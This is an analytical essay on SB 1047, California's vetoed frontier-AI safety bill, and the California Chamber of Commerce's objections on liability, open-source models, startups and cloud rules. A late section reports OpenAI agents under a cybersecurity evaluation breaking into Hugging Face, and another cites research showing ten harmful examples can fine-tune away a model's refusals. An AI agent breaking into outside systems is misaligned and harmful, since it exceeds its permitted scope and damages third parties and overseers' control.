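# The California Chamber of Commerce's case against SB 1047: liability, open-source models, innovation and definitions

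## What would SB 1047 have required, and how did CalChamber oppose it?

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required companies that train the largest AI models to plan for catastrophic risks before training and test for them before release. It would also have let the state's Attorney General sue companies that did not comply. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

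Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was the author of SB 1047. Three organisations sponsored it, which in California means they helped shape it and campaigned for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth movement for AI regulation; and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group. Their case relied on promises the industry had already made. In June, Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action told an Assembly committee that Google, Meta and OpenAI had pledged similar safety work in Seoul a month earlier, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Kagan argued that leaving such pledges voluntary would punish the companies that kept them.

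The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the business opposition to SB 1047. It is a not-for-profit that lobbies in Sacramento and Washington and sells compliance services. It describes itself as the largest broad-based business advocate to government in California (CalChamber, 2024).

### What the final bill required

The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". In the enrolled text, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) at a computing cost above $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on new data, also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024, committee staff estimated that the most advanced models then in existence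 were at roughly a tenth of the main threshold.

Developers would also have kept some responsibility for "covered model derivatives", meaning unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with lighter fine-tuning. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covers only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and stayed within the 3 × 10^25 limit. This looks like a drafting error, since it excludes all cheaper fine-tunes.

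SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other grave harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

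Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and tampering and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, and when the company would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. Its protections had to meet the ordinary negligence standard of reasonable care, which means the precautions a sensible person would take given the risk and the burden of avoiding it. Senior staff had to be responsible for carrying out the protocol, and the company had to publish a redacted copy.

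Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model.

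Before training began, the developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and operation of the model and any derivatives it controlled. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters set during training), for example, would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

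Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these safety duties. Where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that is $10 million, then $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions. Wiener wrongly told the June hearing that the Attorney General could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened". The version then before the committee already allowed action against an imminent threat, and the final penalty clause did not require the harm to be catastrophic.

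Businesses objected less to other parts of the bill, including whistleblower protections, plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models that would approve yearly updates to the computing thresholds.

### How the bill changed

Many arguments about SB 1047 apply to only some versions of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two rounds of amendment in June and two in August alone.

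| Version | Models covered | Central duty | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance | Decide before training whether a "positive safety determination" is possible; if not, adopt safeguards | New Frontier Model Division; certification under penalty of perjury |
| April (last amended 30 April) | Same | Determination becomes an optional "limited duty exemption" | Same |
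| June (5 and 20 June) | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million; large fine-tunes | Exemption abolished; protocol and risk assessment for every covered model | Division moves to another agency, under a new board; perjury penalty stays |
| August (19 and 22 August) | Same, but fine-tunes must also cost over $10 million | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | Division and perjury penalty removed; reports go to the Attorney General |

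A positive safety determination was a developer's finding that it could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities in a model. CalChamber called this a catch-22, because a company could not test a model before training it and could not train it before making the finding. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint with approval in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the June amendments abolished the exemption that came with the finding. It was strange to ask for a finding on an untrained model, as the staff agreed, but CalChamber was wrong that this blocked training. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) explains that a developer that could not make the finding could still train under safeguards, so long as no unreasonable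 risk remained.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day. Wiener's office gave the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the second Senate vote as 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Other tallies put these votes at 48 to 16 and 30 to 9.

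### CalChamber's campaign

CalChamber sent its first coalition letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March. The eight signatories were CalChamber; trade associations for advertisers, manufacturers, market researchers, software firms and internet companies; TechNet, a network of technology executives; and the Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns to limit lawsuits. Ronak Daylami, CalChamber's policy advocate on privacy, signed for all of them. According to CalChamber, she had been chief consultant to the Assembly privacy committee, where she would testify in June.

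In a second letter, on 8 May, CalChamber responded to the April amendments and dismissed the new "limited duty exemption" as a change of name. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the California Land Title Association had joined by then, bringing the number of groups to ten. On 18 June Daylami told the committee that the latest amendments were the most substantial so far but did "very little to mitigate our fundamental concerns". She added that CalChamber was still reviewing them.

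CalChamber's 9 August alert still said that developers must make a positive safety determination before training. The April amendments had already turned that requirement into an optional exemption, and the June amendments had removed the exemption. CalChamber's floor alert to legislators later in August did take account of that month's amendments. It acknowledged that they had addressed the perjury penalty but called the rest of the bill unfixable.

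CalChamber (2024) sent the last appeal to Newsom on 6 September, on behalf of fourteen organisations. The National Venture Capital Association had joined, as had the Los Angeles and San Diego chambers of commerce, the California branch of the National Association of Women Business Owners and two regional technology groups. These newcomers, mostly investors and local business groups, suited an argument CalChamber was by then pressing hard, that the bill would hurt many firms besides "Big Tech". The manufacturers' association and the Software and Information Industry Association were no longer on the list. No AI developer signed any of the three letters in its own name.

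CalChamber made four arguments against the bill in these documents. First, developers would be liable for harm that other people caused with their models. Second, that liability, together with the shutdown duty, would stop companies from releasing large models openly for anyone to download and modify. Third, cost and legal risk would drive AI investment out of California and leave startups without the models they build on. Fourth, the bill's definitions were vague, and it regulated the technology itself when the state should regulate only harmful uses of it.

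CalChamber pressed two further objections, one about Washington and one about cloud computing.

### The federal argument

From March onward the coalition argued that the federal government should handle AI safety, and that a state law would produce a patchwork of conflicting rules. By August, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* claimed that the federal government "IS acting". This claim had some basis. Leading AI companies had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models that posed serious national security risks to notify the government and share their safety test results. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued draft guidance on evaluating such models.

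Wiener agreed at the June hearing that a uniform federal law would be "the ideal approach" and said Congress was free to pass one and override California, but he did not expect it to. Apart from the TikTok ban, he said, Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s, and the House majority leader had just said he saw nothing significant on AI moving there.

The two sides were referring to different branches of government. CalChamber's examples of federal action all came from the executive branch, and a new president can withdraw an executive order in a day. In January 2025, CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) repeated that federal officials were "actively taking action". President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI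 Standards and Innovation.

CalChamber's veto request did account for the coming election. It urged Newsom not to let the uncertain result rush him, since California could still legislate the following year. The state did so with a narrower law, SB 53, so the veto delayed legislation by a year.

The patchwork claim was weaker against the final bill than against the earlier March version. The March version required developers to adopt guidance from a new state agency as well as from NIST. The version the California Legislature passed required them only to consider guidance from NIST, the AI Safety Institute and similar bodies. It did not apply where federal law preempted it, and it exempted work for federal agencies where its terms would strictly conflict with the contract. State and federal rules could still have differed in detail, and complying with both would have added some cost. Newsom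 vetoed the bill but did not accept that California should leave AI regulation to the federal government.

Congress has not since passed a uniform federal AI law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. In late 2026 Congress is still debating whether a federal AI law should override state laws.

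### The rule for cloud providers

SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters able in theory to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing. Fines would have been up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

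Wiener reasoned that a provider selling that much capacity should at least know the buyer. CalChamber called the rule intrusive. It objected to making providers collect personal data and guess what customers meant to do, and it warned that customers would leave American cloud companies.

CalChamber also misquoted the rule for months. Early versions required operators to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, which was vague because deployment could describe many ordinary business uses. The June amendments changed "deploy" to "train", but CalChamber kept quoting "deploy" in its floor alert, in its veto request and again in January 2025. Its privacy complaint also overlooked a clause that let operators accept corporate contact details instead of an individual's.

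A better objection would have been that the final bill did not specify when a provider should use its shutdown capability. The March version required the capability for use "in the event of an emergency". The final text dropped those words and extended the capability to any resources that such a customer used to train or operate models, whether or not the models were covered. A business renting capacity on that scale might reasonably have wanted to know when its provider would use this power. CalChamber, still working from the older wording, told Newsom that the capability was for emergencies.

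## Would the bill have made developers liable for what others did with their models?

CalChamber raised this objection from its first letter to its last. In April 2024, it warned that developers would be liable "for failing to foresee and block any conceivably harmful use" of their models by other people. CalChamber argued in a later letter, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that liability should rest with the user who intended harm.

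There is a serious argument against holding developers liable for what others do with their models. Someone who builds a biological weapon with the help of an AI model has chosen to commit a crime, and the criminal law already punishes that person. The developer has supplied a general-purpose tool to a very large number of people and cannot know what each of them will do with it. CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) gives the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the developer never used. On this argument, the developer should not have to answer for that, perhaps years later.

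CalChamber compared the developer to an engine maker. Speaking for the group on 2 July, Laura Bennett asked legislators to imagine a law for engines above a certain horsepower, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). The maker would have to certify that nobody could use the engine to build a dangerous car, and would then be "automatically liable" for any harm the car did, even if the engine had no defect. Bennett said this would upend product liability law. Her account of existing law was fair for engines, because California courts do not generally hold the maker of a sound component responsible for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it.

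Wiener accepted the comparison but replied that, although a pilot who flies a plane into a building is responsible for doing so, the law also makes the manufacturer follow safety procedures when it designs the plane. Engine makers also face more liability than Bennett's analogy suggests. Since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California has held manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took every reasonable precaution, and carmakers must design for crashes that careless drivers cause. The analogy also understates an AI developer's contribution, because an engine is only one part of a car, while nearly all of a lightly fine-tuned model's abilities come from the company that first trained it.

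### What the final bill made developers answer for

The bill that the California Legislature passed did not impose "automatic" liability, which lawyers call strict liability and which makes a defendant pay for harm however careful it was. To win a case over a model's safety, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's duties, and most of the duties that bore on misuse required reasonable care. CalChamber knew this when it warned of automatic liability "regardless of culpability" in its veto request, because a few paragraphs later it complained that the phrase "reasonable care" was too vague.

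In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had followed that protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

Under the bill, these considerations were "relevant but not conclusive". A company that followed a good protocol would have had a strong but not guaranteed defence.

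The bill also covered only harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or "materially enabled". If the model was combined with other software, the harm was covered only if the model had materially contributed to the danger. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which favours the bill, suggests that judges would often have asked whether the criminal could have done the same thing without the developer's help.

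In June, an opposition witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company feared liability if an arsonist used its forecasts to pick a dry day to start a forest fire. He acknowledged that the bill would not cover his current model, but thought he might one day spend $100 million on training. Even then he would have had little to fear, because the bill excluded harm from information that was reasonably available elsewhere, and an arsonist can learn from many other sources that tomorrow will be dry.

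Other parts of the bill supported CalChamber's worry better than the phrase it chose. The cap of 10 or 30 percent of training costs applied only to civil penalties. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, with no cap, and punitive damages, which in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to a customer in exchange for access to the model. Companies that sell risky components often protect themselves with such terms. A developer could still have refused a customer or imposed conditions on use.

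### Was existing law already broader?

Wiener's main answer, on 18 June and again in July, was that developers already faced more liability than the bill would create. According to CalMatters, he told the privacy committee that some people had urged him to include strict liability and that he had refused. He had also refused to let private citizens sue under the bill. Under ordinary tort law, by contrast, anyone harmed by a model of any size could sue its developer, even for harm below $500 million.

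The relevant part of tort law is negligence, under which a victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. The duty generally extends to harm that a sensible person would have foreseen. The defendant need not have foreseen the exact event, only the general kind of harm, so CalChamber's description of a developer who must predict "any and all conceivable uses" does not fit negligence law either.

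Liability is harder to predict when someone else's crime causes the harm. Courts once tended to hold that a deliberate crime ended the defendant's responsibility. Under the modern rule, set out in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores broken locks after a series of burglaries can be liable for the next one. An AI developer whose own tests showed that its model gave useful help with nerve agents would struggle to argue that a nerve-agent attack was unforeseeable.

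California's courts have not settled how far this goes for someone who makes and sells a lawful product. In 1993 a gunman killed eight people at a San Francisco office building, and survivors and relatives sued Navegar, which had made two of the guns, for negligence. The California Supreme Court ruled for Navegar in 2001, but it relied on a state statute that protected gun makers, which the legislature repealed the next year. No such statute protected AI developers in 2024.

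Legal scholars who have studied the question mostly agree with Wiener about developers' exposure to liability, and also with his concession that the law was "a little unsettled". In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey found that developers faced significant liability from third parties' misuse of their models, but that courts in different states might treat this liability very differently. They added that developers could substantially increase their exposure by falling behind the industry's leading safety practices. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil worried that negligence law required too little of developers, because they could take all the usual precautions and still expose the public to a large risk. He proposed strict liability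 for some AI harms, which CalChamber thought SB 1047 already contained.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, disputed Wiener's account. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener about the July version, argues that existing liability is limited because contracts govern most software use, and courts usually refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses in such cases. That limit would give developers little protection in the disasters the bill was about, because people killed by a weapon have no contract with the developer and their losses are not purely financial. The argument is stronger for cyberattacks. In 2019, the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover income lost because of the Aliso Canyon gas leak if they had suffered no injury or property damage. A cyberattack on the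 power grid could cause many losses of that kind, and the bill's provision for damages might have covered some of them.

Wiener claimed the bill was "dramatically narrower" than existing law, and it was narrower in who could sue and which models it covered. But it allowed suits earlier than negligence law, which mostly applies only after someone has been hurt. The June version limited the Attorney General's remedies to cases of harm or imminent danger. The final version kept that condition only for civil penalties, so the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction over any violation, even before any harm had occurred.

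The bill would have added its narrow liability to the broad liability that developers already had. A developer would have faced suits from the Attorney General as well as from everyone who could already sue. Joe Patterson, a Republican assemblyman, asked Wiener in June whether the bill stopped other litigation, and Wiener said it did not. The bill might also have helped private plaintiffs. California's Evidence Code lets a court presume negligence when a defendant has broken a safety law and so caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. Victims could not have sued under SB 1047 itself, but they could have tried to use a violation of it to establish that presumption.

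Wiener was also wrong to tell the June hearing that a developer which had done its safety evaluation was "protected", because the bill separately banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company that tested its model carefully, found that it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and released it anyway would have broken the law. In July Wiener described the bill more accurately, saying that a developer could be liable if it skipped the evaluation or violated another provision.

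This ban was also the part of the bill closest to what CalChamber feared, because the clause did not mention reasonable care. If a company had tested diligently but missed a danger that later proved serious, a court would probably have judged the risk by what a competent developer could have known at the time, since lawyers normally use "unreasonable" that way. But the bill did not spell this out, and an amendment of a few words would have removed the doubt.

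### Could release be reasonable if some risk remained?

CalChamber asked Newsom whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if its developer could not "totally eliminate" the possibility that someone would use it for a weapon.

A law that forbids unreasonable risks still permits some risk, and reasonable care does not require eliminating it. A well-known test of carelessness comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under this test, a defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. That expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by how much the precaution would have reduced its probability.

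Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster costing $10 billion.

| Precautions | Added cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| Testing and basic safeguards | $3 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |
| A further round of safeguards | $20 million | 1 in 20,000 | $500,000 |

Testing and basic safeguards cost $3 million and prevent $9 million of expected harm, so skipping them would be careless. The further round costs $20 million and prevents only $500,000 of expected harm, so a developer could reasonably decline it. If the disaster then happened, the developer would not have been negligent, but under strict liability it would owe the whole $10 billion. The $3 million figure is plausible for testing. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities,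 told the June hearing that such tests cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to single-digit millions and took less than ten weeks.

The basic safeguards still leave an expected harm of $1 million, and whether to release the model depends on the benefits of releasing it. If those are worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the public, the remaining risk looks reasonable.

But nobody knows the probabilities. If the chance of disaster without any precautions were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be only $100,000, and even the basic safeguards would look like a waste of money. The size of the harm matters just as much. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion if we value each life at $10 million, which is within the range American regulators use. The further round of safeguards would then prevent $500 million of expected harm for $20 million, and it would be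 careless not to pay for it. Another $500 million of expected harm would still remain, which would put the case for releasing the model at all in doubt.

Juries do not do this arithmetic, and they decide after a disaster, when it is bound to look more likely than it did beforehand. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a staff analysis of an early version of the bill, also notes that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, but says the bill used it so often that developers might struggle to tell what they had to do. I think what remains of CalChamber's objection is that a developer could have released a model with some risk left but could not have been sure in advance that a court would agree with its estimate. Developers have the same problem under ordinary negligence law.

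### Who answers for a fine-tuned model?

Under the bill, responsibility for a fine-tuned copy of a model would have passed from the original developer to the company that fine-tuned it only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Wiener offered this rule to the open-source community as a concession.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that developers could guarantee a model's safety across all the fine-tuning for which the bill would hold them responsible. "It is not clear that this is possible", they wrote. The original developer would have remained responsible until someone fine-tuned the model with nearly a third of the computing power needed to reach the bill's main threshold. The staff used GPT-4 to show that far less fine-tuning can change a model. According to leaked specifications that they thought roughly accurate, OpenAI trained GPT-4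 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's own guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one for every 65 million in the original training.

The gap is even larger when measured in computation. If a model at the 10^26 threshold had also been trained on 13 trillion tokens, and computation rose in proportion to tokens, fine-tuning it on 200,000 more would take about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The limit was about 20 million times higher. Hardly any customer would have crossed it, so Wiener's concession did little for the original developer.

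Fine-tuning on two hundred thousand tokens can alter a model's tone or weaken its refusals, but it is unlikely to teach weapons design to a model that knows nothing about it. Light fine-tuning is dangerous mostly because it uncovers what the model can already do, and a developer can test for that by fine-tuning a copy itself. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that ten harmful examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to strip the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. After that result, no large developer could call this kind of tampering unforeseeable. CalChamber's example, in which a third party supplies its own specialised weapons data, is more difficult, because the developer may not have that data to test with.

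Before June, the bill set the limit at 25 percent of the computing used to train the original model. The June amendments replaced that with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which a state agency could change from 2027 as evidence accumulated. For a model at the main threshold, the old limit would have been 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new one did not help its developer. The $10 million cost condition that the legislature added in August protected smaller companies that fine-tune models, but not the original developer. The condition would also have had little effect at first, because if 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost $30 million, well above the $10 million minimum.

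The original developer got more help from two other changes in August. The bill now required it to take reasonable care, where the June version had required "reasonable assurance" that derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk. The bill also now held it responsible only for harm that its model had caused or *materially* enabled. These changes answered much of the staff's doubt, since a developer had to take sensible precautions against what people were likely to do rather than vouch for every fine-tuned copy.

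The final bill left cheap fine-tunes out of its definition of a derivative, apparently through a drafting error. This probably would not have freed developers from liability, because the original covered model could still have materially enabled a harm caused by a cheap fine-tune, and the safety protocol still had to address later modifications. A developer's lawyers would certainly have cited the omission, though.

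### California's suit against OpenAI

Since the veto, California has begun to test what the law can do without SB 1047. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

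The suit supports Wiener's claim that a developer could face litigation without his bill, but it doesn't test CalChamber's argument about other people's crimes. OpenAI was running its own agents in an internal evaluation. No customer misused them, so OpenAI cannot point to a criminal who came between its conduct and the harm. It will also find it hard to blame the agents. AB 316, a California bill that Newsom signed in October 2025, bars developers and users from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

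This would not have been an easy case for the state under SB 1047. The bill's ban on risky releases did not apply to a model that a developer was using only for reasonable evaluation. If the model was large enough to be covered, the duties that began before training would have applied, including the duty to take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But a break-in at one company is far less serious than mass casualties or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the same failures created a risk of harm on that scale.

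## Would it have stopped open-source releases and driven startups and investment away?

CalChamber's worry about liability was greatest for open-source models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. A company that offers a model only through its own service can monitor for misuse, close a customer's account or switch the model off. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses this control over other people's copies. Someone working on a private computer can remove the safeguards and share the result, and the developer may never find out.

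### Could a developer shut down a model it had given away?

In March 2024, CalChamber argued in its first letter that two of the bill's duties did not fit open models. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but they cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. It also required them to report safety incidents, which in CalChamber's view would mean monitoring everything anyone did with the model.

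The complaint about reporting was weak from the start. CalChamber acknowledged in the same letter that a developer had to report an incident only if it learned of one, or of facts that gave it good reason to believe one had happened.

The complaint about shutdown was stronger. Wiener first tried to answer it by exempting models obtained under a licence that the developer did not grant case by case or negotiate separately. Standard open-source licences fit that description because anyone can accept them without asking, but few readers would have guessed this. CalChamber called the exemption "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" in a letter quoted by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the committee rewrote the exemption in June.

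Under the committee's wording, a developer had to be able to shut down its training, its covered model and any derivatives it controlled. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the developer did not have to be able to shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The incident-reporting requirement had the same limit. The committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

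Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener on 2 August that under this text developers would still have to shut down models outside their control, because the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. This gap mattered less than the firm claimed, since every downloaded copy was a derivative. Even so, Wiener was too confident nine days later when he told Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that the bill was "clear" that developers need not be able to shut down models they had open-sourced. Later that month the legislature closed the gap by adding the missing words.

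CalChamber's June letter credited Wiener's earlier amendments with "important steps in responding to the open-source community". On 18 June Daylami agreed that the committee's changes helped to clarify the shutdown duty, but objected that a developer might still have to shut down harmless products built on its model. Yet in late August CalChamber told legislators that the bill would prevent the open release of large models. Under that heading it discussed only liability for what other people did with a model, and no longer mentioned its original reasons, the shutdown and reporting duties.

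### What open developers would still have had to do

The California Legislature's final text did not ban open release, but it made the decision to release harder. Its required tests and its ban on unreasonably risky releases also covered copies that other people modified.

| Duty in the final bill | Model on the developer's own service | Open model after download |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to stop it | No duty for copies that others control |
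| Incident reports | Within 72 hours of learning of an incident | No duty for copies that others control |
| Testing for later modifications | Developer can limit what customers modify | Anyone can modify anything |
| Reasonable safeguards | Developer can add or repair them after release | Users can remove them |

Suppose a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen but has been trained to refuse. A company that hosts the model can filter requests, watch for suspicious users and fix weaknesses as people find them, and with those protections the remaining risk might be reasonable. If the company publishes the weights, a user can remove the refusals cheaply and in private. The developer would therefore have to judge an open model roughly as if its safeguards did not exist, and it could not reverse the release if it judged wrongly.

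CalChamber was right that the bill would have burdened open models more than closed ones. But this is because nobody can recall published weights, so any law that took the risks of release seriously would have had much the same effect. SB 1047 would have stopped the release only of models that were still dangerous after accounting for what the public could already find elsewhere.

OpenAI has since shown that a developer can do this kind of testing. Before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Eric Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that these copies still fell short of OpenAI's own threshold for high risk. A smaller developer might struggle to find the specialists and data for such a test, but would rarely have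 had a covered model.

Some of the bill's minor duties fit open models badly. Developers would have had to keep their test records for as long as a model was available to the public, plus five years, which for published weights could mean forever. They would also have had to take reasonable care that people could trace harm to the modified model that caused it, though the bill required this only "to the extent reasonably possible". A modified copy on a private computer may leave no trace.

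### Would the bill have regulated startups?

CalChamber mostly argued that startups would suffer indirectly, while Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill would regulate them directly. But the $100 million threshold excluded nearly every startup, including the weather-forecasting company whose witness had testified alongside CalChamber.

Wiener also overstated his answer when he told Lofgren that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies". It contained no exemption for either. A young company that spent more than $100 million on computing for one model would have had the same duties as Google. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. That point is weaker than it sounds, because the $100 million threshold applied to computing for a single model, and money raised for training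 may also pay for failed experiments and for several models.

Other parts of the firm's case were wrong. It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the duties fell only on those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one on a very large scale. It also warned that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That limit applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and none of the three models was covered. One of them was Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model Meta had released. Meta reported that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the main threshold, so SB 1047 would not have applied to its release.

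The firm's appeal to Moore's Law, the trend towards cheaper computing, also weakened its conclusion. The state could adjust the computing threshold from 2027 but could not lower the $100 million floor, which rose with inflation. If the price of computing halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and the bill would no longer apply to it.

For the few startups above the floor, testing would have been affordable. Painter estimated in June, in remarks CalMatters transcribed, that tests might add 0.3 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run if they cost $300,000, or 9 percent if they cost $9 million. On a $1 billion run, even $9 million is under 1 percent. METR took no position on the bill, but it works with AI companies on such tests. Painter's figures were for 2024 models and left out audits, security and lawyers, and tests might cost more once models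 come closer to dangerous capabilities. Such costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's size, so they would have burdened a startup just over the floor more than Google, but they would still have been small compared with the startup's spending on computing.

### Would startups have lost the models they build on?

The indirect argument was stronger. Few companies can spend $100 million on a model, so startups and universities often use models that larger companies release for free. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren argued that liability for other people's misuse would lead developers to stop releasing open models. Opponents especially feared that Meta would close its models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI, warned that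 startups would have to rely more on proprietary systems.

This argument requires the bill only to discourage open release, not to prevent it. A company that gives its model away loses less by keeping it private than a company that earns revenue from selling access, so even a modest legal risk might change its mind. CalChamber told Newsom that startups stood to lose the chance to build on "the latest, more capable AI models".

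Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known version of this case in *Fortune* on 6 August, and CalChamber quoted it at length three days later. Li said the bill would do most harm to the public sector, universities and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the tech giants. She asked how universities could train students without access to the right models, and called the bill's restrictions a "death knell" for academic AI. Li had also co-founded World Labs, an AI startup whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz.

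Li relied heavily on the shutdown duty, fearing that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. By August the duty did not cover downloaded copies, so this fear was mistaken. Her concern about access does not depend on the duty, though. If Meta had kept its next large model private for any reason, her students could not have studied its weights.

The shutdown duty was a bigger problem for startups that rented access to closed models than for those running downloaded copies of open ones, which would keep working if the developer switched off its own service. The final bill required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure before a shutdown, but it did not mention ordinary business customers.

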